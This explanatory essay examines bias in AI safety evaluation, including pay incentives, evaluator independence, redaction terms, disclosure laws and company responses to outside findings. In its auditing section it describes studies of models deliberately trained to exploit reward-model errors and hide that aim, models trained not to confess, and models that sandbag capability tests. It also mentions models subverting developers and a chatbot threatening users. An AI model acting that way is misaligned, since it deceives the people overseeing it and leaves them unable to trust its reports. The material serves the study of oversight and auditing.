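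Blinding has practical limits, since reviewers may recognise a model's writing style and nobody can plan for every strange behaviour. People who already know a result can still ask how they would have judged the opposite one. Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested this in *Considering the opposite* (1984). They gave students with strong views on the death penalty two studies that reached opposite conclusions about whether it deters murder. Students told to be fair and unbiased still favoured the study that agreed with them. The bias disappeared among those told to ask themselves whether they would have judged each study's methods the same way if its results had been reversed.

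A safety team could easily do this exercise by asking whether it would have called a failed test unrealistic if the model had passed. Babcock's negotiators similarly became less biased after listing the weaknesses of their own case. But longer lists can backfire. In an experiment by Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker, people who had to think of ten ways an event could have turned out differently found it hard, and became more convinced that the actual outcome had been inevitable. Asking a team for two or three serious objections may therefore work better than giving it a long form to fill in.

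### Testing the auditors with planted flaws

Even unbiased reviewers need to know how often their methods miss a real problem. Physicists looking for gravitational waves tested theirs in 2010, when a few insiders secretly added a fake signal to the data. The rest of the team found it, spent months analysing it and drafted a paper before learning it was fake. A developer can similarly plant a flaw in a model and test whether its auditors find it. A clean result is then harder to overrate because the auditors have a record of hits and misses.

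*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a test of whether teams could find a flaw deliberately trained into a model. The researchers trained the model to exploit supposed errors in the systems that score its answers during training, and to conceal that objective. One supposed error was giving recipes higher scores if they contained chocolate, so the model added chocolate where it did not belong. Four teams had three days to discover what was wrong with the model, and three succeeded. The team that failed could only converse with the model, while the others could also study its internal workings and training data.

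One miss in four implies a miss rate of 25%, but with so few teams the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 81%. The earlier calculation assumed that a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous before any test. A pass would lower that risk to 2.8% if auditors miss 25% of dangerous models, and to between about 0.1% and 8.6% across that 1% to 81% range. If auditors examined 60 flawed models and missed none, they could be fairly confident that their miss rate was below 5%, which would bring the risk after a pass below 0.6%.

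Later projects have used more models. Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour for *AuditBench* (2026), and had an AI agent investigate them. The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models that had learned it from written documents were easier to catch than those that had learned it from examples, and extra training not to confess made models even harder to catch. A miss rate measured on one type of planted flaw may therefore be badly wrong for another, or for a flaw that arises by accident.

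Auditors also behave differently when they know there is something to find. In Marks's exercise, a team could suspect everything without risking a false accusation, because there was no sound model. The UK AI Security Institute avoided this problem in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), where only some of the five models deliberately underperformed on tests of their abilities. The auditors could not reliably tell which ones. Retraining brought out the hidden abilities but sometimes improved the other models too, so it could produce false alarms.

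A developer that plants its own flaws can choose easy ones, or publish only the audits that went well. Letting outsiders plant the flaws and recording every audit would be safer. Ideally, the auditors would not know which models are part of the exercise, but this is hard to arrange when everyone at the company knows which model is about to launch.

### Cash instead of shares

The safeguards so far change how people handle evidence, but a developer can also reduce what they stand to gain from reading it optimistically. Suppose a safety evaluator holds $4 million in company shares, and a finding of danger would lower the company's value by 5%. Reporting it would cost the evaluator $200,000. If the developer had paid the evaluator the same total in cash, the evaluator would not face that particular loss.

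One objection is that money may be a minor influence compared with colleagues, status, belief in the company's mission, or having a side to argue, as Spamann's law students did. Employees who have promised their shares to charity still want the price to rise. If safety researchers were paid less overall, rather than the same amount in cash, good ones could also leave to work on making models more capable. Colleagues may even find a warning more persuasive when it comes from someone who would lose money if it were heeded.

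Some employees with shares say they never think about them when arguing for costly precautions. That is weak evidence that the shares don't influence them, since people rarely notice their own bias. The Gujarat experiment is only indirect evidence for paying employees in cash instead, because it changed more than the auditors' pay and did not involve shares.

There is no direct comparison of risk estimates from safety staff paid in cash and those paid in shares. A developer could offer to convert the shares of a randomly chosen half of its evaluators into cash of equal value, then ask all the evaluators for private estimates based on the same evidence. If the two groups' estimates did not differ, the developer could concentrate on other sources of bias.

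### Reporting lines and dissent

Evaluators may also soften their findings if their promotion depends on a manager who wants to launch. A separate reporting line protects them from this pressure and lets them take bad news to someone with the power to act on it. At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance with the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. If the company justifies a decision partly by comparing its own risk with that of competitors, its board and a separate trust must approve the risk report.

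Other developers' arrangements are weaker or less clear, according to the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could stop a deployment without its executives' agreement. Some power to overrule may be sensible, because safety staff can make mistakes. If leaders had to record their reasons each time they overruled safety staff, others could later check whether they did it mostly to speed up releases.

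The study of two teams at one rating agency gives some support for separation, since the team further from sales made more accurate judgements. But a separate office can lack independence. NASA set up a new safety office at its headquarters after the Challenger accident, but investigators of the 2003 loss of the shuttle Columbia found that safety staff elsewhere in the agency still depended on the shuttle programme for much of their funding.

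Protecting employees who dissent helps counter selective disclosure and silence from people who fear for their jobs. Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of its policy anonymously and gives many of them access to unredacted risk reports, so more people can notice if the public version leaves out something important. The Future of Life Institute found that only two of nine companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, had published a whistleblowing policy. Even the best policies scored close to zero on some criteria for investigating reports. A company's practice can also be worse than its policy. The institute's reviewers criticised Meta for enforcing an agreement that barred a former employee from disparaging the company. Legal protection for whistleblowers could help where a company's own rules fail.

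Employees who are free to raise concerns can still be overruled, as Thiokol's engineers were before the Challenger launch. AI companies have not published figures on how often an internal objection changed a release, so it is hard to tell whether their reporting channels make any difference.

Employees may have more influence when they act together. According to Fortune (2026), more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter asking the US government to help create a way to slow AI development if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours, and some people in the industry credited it with the training pauses that followed. But the companies' models had caused serious incidents, which may have been reason enough to pause. Anthropic's chief executive also signed the letter, so it is weak evidence about whether a junior employee could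 safely object alone.

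## Safeguards outside the developer

An outside evaluator has no product to launch, but it usually needs the developer's cooperation, which gives the developer ways to influence the evaluator's conclusions. Brundage (2026) points out that AI systems receive less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supplies. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or on assessors they select.

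### How a developer can influence an evaluator

Payment is the most obvious way for a developer to influence an outside evaluator, but it doesn't apply to every evaluator. METR relies on donations, and in August 2026 it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months. Developers do give it free use of their models. They also control access to unreleased models, training records and staff, which donors cannot supply.

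An evaluator that wants to keep this access has a reason to soften its reports even if nobody threatens it. Suppose a developer invites an evaluator back 90% of the time after a mild report and 60% of the time after a harsh one. An evaluator that always writes mild reports can expect nine more assessments, but one harsh report now would reduce that to six. Staff who think their work protects the public might soften a finding to keep doing that work, so expected benefit to society can bias evaluators as well as developers.

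A developer can also offer jobs to an evaluator's staff, or try to buy the organisation. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions a press report that OpenAI considered paying over $5 billion for Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire, Apollo, METR and Transluce as its four outside assessors.

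The developer usually helps choose the questions too. METR's first alignment assessment under the November agreement covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. METR sets its own priorities within that run, but a clean result would be little evidence about other runs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports a similar concern from Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, that an evaluator who tests only a model may miss what the software around it adds, since better software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

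Finally, a developer can redact a report. This may leave the evaluator's conclusion intact while removing the evidence readers would need to check it.

### The AEF-1 standard and its gaps

The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of evaluation organisations that Transluce founded and chairs. In December 2025 it published AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations with a checklist that evaluators can fill in. The standard requires the developer to have no organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Evaluators must also disclose potential conflicts of interest, including shares in the developer's competitors and staff who work for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation.

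On 3 December 2026, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman objected in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the question about employment in these rules covers only people who hold both jobs at once. It misses people who have just left the developer, have just finished consulting for it or are waiting to hear about a job there. Scientific journals commonly ask about recent years as well. *PNAS*, for example, counts interests from the 48 months before submission.

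He gives three examples:

- One member of METR's team at Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job during the assessment. The checklist still said "No" to simultaneous employment.
- A researcher who left OpenAI for METR contributed to METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. The report's checklist did not mention the earlier job.
- A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI and contributed to the system card for GPT-4o later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.

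These cases show gaps in the form, but not that anybody softened a finding. Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's own list of disclosures, so METR disclosed more than the checklist required. Adding questions about recent and prospective employers would still be easy. Barring everyone who had worked for a developer in the past four years would be harder, because few people understand the most advanced models without having worked on them.

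AEF-1 also requires evaluators to disclose whether a competitor owns shares in them, but it does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. A competitor's investment would be more likely to encourage harsh findings than mild ones, and there is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology have a stricter rule for panels that write treatment guidelines. A member with ties to the maker of a competing product may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations.

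Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and that it cannot address an evaluator's hope of future access. He illustrates several gaps with an invented story. A man founds an AI company with his sister, and their father invests in it. The man gives his sister his shares and leaves to start an evaluation group, which their father's charity funds. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. Bak-Coleman says that no specific question on the checklist would reveal any of these conflicts.

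Better disclosure questions could reveal the job offer and the father's investment, but they would not resolve the conflict created by an evaluator's interest in being given access again. Every evaluator that hopes to work with the developer again has this conflict, so disclosing it would not help readers tell a strict evaluator from a lenient one. Reducing the conflict requires changing who grants access.

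The Forum has since asked for stronger protection. More than a hundred people signed its September 2026 open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, about evaluators who work inside a developer. The letter calls for protection against retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report, and opposes any payment that depends on the findings. It describes AEF-1 as one example of suitable terms and says far more work is needed. But banning such payments would not by itself stop a developer from paying one evaluator a flat fee this year and hiring a more lenient one next year.

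### Shared funders and a shared movement

Many evaluators have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose donors have given heavily to research on AI risk. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that critics had attacked some evaluators over these ties. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traced such ties among the Forum's twelve members. Bak-Coleman describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund charities that fund evaluators, and staff who move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He compares this to a charity with oil money paying for assessments of BP and Shell.

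He expects defenders to reply that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold theirs. He answers that the structure matters more than individual intentions, and that evaluators also need the public to see them as independent. He quotes METR's own test for conflicts of interest, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less.

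Outside groups' ties to donors and developers do not all encourage the same error. A donor with shares in an AI company benefits from reassuring findings, while a donor who has spent years warning about extinction may prefer alarming ones. Nobody has measured which influence is stronger. They may not cancel out, since a group could exaggerate distant dangers and still be too lenient with the developer that gives it access.

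A shared background also makes agreement between evaluators less informative, because four organisations that hire from the same circle may overlook the same problem. Under the conditions in the Forum's letter, developers would use several organisations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements, which partly addresses this. The letter's signatories include Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who has criticised attempts to estimate the probability of catastrophe from AI. Support for the conditions therefore extends beyond one movement, but the evaluators themselves may be less varied.

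### Vetoes, redactions and access

Developers loosened their control over publication during 2026, and evaluators gained more freedom to describe what was missing:

| Assessment | What the developer could do | What the evaluator could tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with several developers, published in May | Withdraw partway through, or redact its own non-public information | That redactions were highly relevant, if METR judged so |
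| METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment section, October | Veto the review or redact any part | That Anthropic made no redactions |
| METR's work inside Anthropic, published in November | Redact non-public information in agreed categories, with no veto | Whether findings depended significantly on redacted material |
| Apollo's work inside OpenAI, announced in November | Ask for redaction of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affect the conclusions |

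Companies could withdraw from METR's pilot if they disliked the direction of the work, which could have worked somewhat like a veto. However, they had to decide without having approved a draft, since METR sent them one a week before publication only to notify them. Companies also removed some interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not mention every removal.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the terms for the work that led to METR's November assessment. Six METR employees received company equipment, desks and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic said that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess. But as EconoTimes notes, Anthropic decides whether a passage falls into a category it may redact. An outside arbitrator could make that decision instead, which would matter most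 when a fact is both commercially sensitive and embarrassing.

METR used its new right to disclose Anthropic's redactions and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers knew how much of the argument they were taking on trust. If Anthropic had been able to veto publication, readers might never have learned that the assessment existed.

OpenAI's terms are stricter about publishing what staff say. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to examine whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers, whether models did so in testing or internal use, and whether anyone would notice the reasoning behind it. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may say when OpenAI declines to confirm something. This protects OpenAI from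 one employee's mistake, but it could also keep an accurate warning out of the report if only one employee can provide it.

Mowshowitz welcomed the four assessors but thinks the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's September promise to give evaluators the same access as an employee. OpenAI instead grants access to whatever each evaluation needs. That is enough to investigate a known question, but an evaluator that must say beforehand which records it wants may miss an unexpected problem.

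### Publishing the evidence

Cotra thinks it is too early to judge whether a developer's safety claims are correct, because most of them are too vague to prove or disprove. She wants evaluators to produce more evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that readers can form their own views. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, she describes three benefits of this approach.

If developers published more detailed safety reports, they could learn safety methods from one another. Legal and social obstacles make it hard for competitors to share details privately, so researchers read rivals' public reports, which are rarely detailed enough to copy from. With more detailed reports, scientists outside the companies could also help set standards, and readers could tell which evaluators do good work. Developers would then find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator.

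The earlier example of a passed test shows how large this last benefit could be. In that example, a model had a 10% chance of being dangerous, and a safe model passed 95% of the time. Suppose an evaluator publishes only its verdict, and that a strict evaluator would clear 10% of dangerous models while a friendly one would clear 90%. A reader who is sure the evaluator is strict should estimate a 1.2% risk that a cleared model is dangerous. If the reader thinks there is a 30% chance that the evaluator is friendly, the expected share of dangerous models cleared rises to 34%, and the risk estimate rises to 3.8%. Publishing the evidence could remove most of that difference without any change to the model or the test.

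Anthropic objects that some evidence could help malicious users or competing developers. This objection is most convincing for evidence about how fast AI is improving, because an explanation of the speed-up may also show how to copy it. It is less convincing for evidence about how often a monitor misses misbehaviour, which would mostly help competitors become safer. But a detailed list of a monitor's weaknesses could teach an attacker, or a later model trained on it, how to avoid detection.

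Several compromises would keep part of the benefit. In its letter, the Forum asks for time limits on redactions, which suits commercial secrets that lose their value as methods change. According to the UK's AI Security Institute, Canada's AI safety institute has argued for maximum transparency about an evaluation's purpose and methods but would withhold details such as dangerous chemical and biological data. A second evaluator could read the full evidence under a confidentiality agreement and report whether it reaches the same conclusion.

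Cotra accepts that evaluators cannot publish everything. Her team's report on the Hugging Face attack included an appendix on methods, but not the prompts or code. She believes a careful reader could still interpret the findings about as well as she can. Independent experts could test this by estimating the risk from the published report, then again after seeing the confidential material. If their estimates hardly changed, the published evidence was probably sufficient.

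### Letting someone else choose and pay

Publication helps readers spot a lenient evaluator, but the developer still chooses whom to invite. The pollution auditors in Gujarat became much more honest when a third party assigned them at random, paid them from a central fund and repeated some of their measurements. Proposals for AI include parts of this system.

The Federation of American Scientists wants an independent clearinghouse to accredit evaluators and fund their work. Tech Policy Press's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund, which would be steadier than donations. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, would convene the founding members and provide the initial funding.

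Paying evaluators from a common fund would stop any one developer from threatening an evaluator's income. But all developers gain from mild evaluations, so if they controlled the fund, they could still favour lenient evaluators. Credit ratings rose when agencies began charging the issuers they rated, even though the agencies had many clients. Developers could supply the money while someone else assigns evaluators to companies.

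The same condition applies to any industry body that sets standards for evaluation. Curi reported that by September 2026, industry figures, policy specialists and businesses were debating how to regulate AI in a way that people would trust. It makes sense to involve developers because they know which tests are practical, but they might write standards that they already meet. The Frontier Model Forum's report on outside assessment recommends it "where appropriate", which leaves the developer to judge when that is.

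State institutes, such as the UK's, take no money from developers. But an institute that relies on voluntary cooperation still needs developers to invite it back, and its government may want the country's AI companies to succeed or its armed forces to get a model quickly. A government can also shrink an inconvenient evaluator, as the cuts to the Pentagon's test office show. A legal right to access and a budget that ministers could not easily cut would better protect an institute.

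Repeat checks are the hardest part to copy. A second evaluator could redo a random fifth of assessments without seeing the first conclusions, but two evaluators can agree and both be wrong about whether a model would seek power. As a partial substitute, a clearinghouse could slip deliberately flawed models into its assignments, since it would know the right answers for those. It could then give more work to the evaluators who catch the flaws without raising many false alarms.

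Random assignment also needs enough qualified evaluators to choose from. If only five organisations can assess a frontier model and three have close ties to its developer, only two independent candidates remain. Solaiman adds that evaluators' inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare. Random assignment would therefore require common methods, or a developer's result could depend heavily on which evaluator was drawn. Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support evaluators who work inside companies, including their funding, access and independence.

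### What the law requires

When Stephen Casper and two colleagues compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025, none fully required independent assessments of AI risk, and the United States had no national duty to report incidents. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argued for both. Since then California and New York have passed laws on frontier AI, and the European Union has begun to apply its AI Act to the most capable models. The main rules for large developers are:

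| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | RAISE Act | AI Act |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Disclosure | Public safety framework, and a summary of risk assessments with each new model | Similar to California | Mostly to the regulator |
| Outside evaluation | Optional, but the developer must say how far it used it | Optional | In a voluntary code, with exceptions |
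| Reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff who work on safety risks | General state employment law | General EU whistleblower law |

California's law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. The law can therefore punish a company that publishes an estimate of 1.2% while believing the figure is 5.5%. A company that sincerely arrived at 1.2% through motivated reasoning would probably escape punishment if its reasoning looked reasonable. The exemption is sensible, because few developers would publish estimates if every honest error were illegal.

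The law also lets developers redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security. They must describe the nature of the redactions and the reason for them, and keep the full version for five years, so a regulator could later compare it with the redacted one. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The strictest duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, for which one fine would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Embarrassment or a lawsuit from investors may be a stronger deterrent.

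European regulators have more power. The European Commission can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. That would take the choice of evaluator away from the developer. The voluntary code calls for outside evaluators for the riskiest models but makes exceptions, such as when a developer cannot find a qualified one.

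Record-keeping duties matter because companies otherwise have a reason to avoid keeping records. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning businesses that an engineer's email about a possible fault could help an opponent in court. A developer that follows such advice may have little evidence of danger because staff avoided recording it. Disclosure laws weaken this incentive by making missing records a legal risk too. They could also encourage lawyers to draft long, cautious documents that say as little as possible.

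### How much evidence a rule needs

Ambiguous evidence also affects whether governments make rules, because opponents of new rules often argue that the evidence is too weak. Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor have written that estimates of catastrophic risk mean little because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions". Martin Casado, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, wants governments to keep existing rules until they understand what risk AI adds beyond that of other software.

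Casper and colleagues reply that demands for better evidence encourage neglect of risks, because the available evidence is already biased. Developers disclose selectively, and harms that are slow, subtle or unprecedented are hard to study. In early 2023, for example, users found that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes threatened them, but Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. Better evidence is unlikely to become available if those who hold it have no duty to release it.

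They also compare recent arguments about AI with those of tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which called for more research to delay regulation. They found that an article calling for evidence-based AI policy did not list the business ties of five of its seventeen authors, including a Meta vice president and founders of AI companies. Readers deserved to know about these ties, but the ties don't refute the article. People also ask for evidence in good faith, and the comparison with tobacco shows only that such requests can be a delaying tactic.

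The objection to Casper and colleagues is that weak evidence could then justify almost any restriction if the imagined disaster is large enough. A mistaken rule might delay useful medicines, favour large companies that can afford lawyers, or stay in place long after its justification has gone. Casper and colleagues partly accept this. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it, for example by requiring them to register models or document risks. They think uncertainty can justify postponing a ban, but is a reason to introduce disclosure requirements now.

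An invented example shows when this works. A rule is worth having if

*p* × *e* × *H* > *K*,

where *p* is the chance of a disaster, *e* is the share of that chance the rule would remove, *H* is the harm and *K* is the cost of the rule. Let the harm be $1 trillion. A restriction that costs $10 billion and halves the risk is worthwhile if *p* exceeds 2%. A disclosure rule that costs $50 million and removes only 1% of the risk is worthwhile if *p* exceeds 0.5%, so it needs less evidence of danger. But if it removes only 0.1% of the risk, *p* has to exceed 5%, and the cheap rule becomes harder to justify than the expensive one.

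California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a similar distinction. In 2024 he vetoed a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of large models, saying that policy must rest on empirical evidence. A year later he signed the state's disclosure law. Casper and colleagues acknowledge the fear that disclosure will lead to stricter rules, but reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers. Their reply depends on policymakers interpreting the information well, and people who gain from alarm can also interpret an ambiguous disclosure in their own favour.

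### Whether companies act on outside findings

The value of disclosure and outside evaluation depends on whether anyone acts on the results. Casper and three other researchers looked for evidence of such action in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, November 2026). They collected 449 reports on frontier models by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, covering March 2023 to August 2026, and extracted 1,120 findings. They classified 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks.

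Of the 211 adverse findings, 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those 179 (86%), the researchers found no public response from the company, such as a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that was specific, proportionate to the risk and explicitly linked to the finding. Governments or other policy bodies took up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

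The study measures visible responses, so it probably understates how often companies acted. A developer may fix a fault without announcing it, or announce the fix without crediting the outsider who found the fault. It may also replace the model before anyone responds. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154 findings, the share they acted on would be 57% rather than 14%. Casper had also argued for stronger regulation before the study and signed the Forum's letter, which could have influenced borderline decisions about what counted as a proportionate response. Independent coders could check those decisions without knowing which company each finding concerned.

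A company that does not respond to a finding may have read it optimistically, but it may also have agreed that the risk was real and decided that fixing it cost too much, or had good technical reasons to think the evaluator was wrong. Requiring companies to reply to each significant finding, with reasons, would help to distinguish these explanations. Evaluators could then retest the model to see whether a promised fix had worked, and compare the company's reasons for dismissing bad results with its reasons for accepting good ones.
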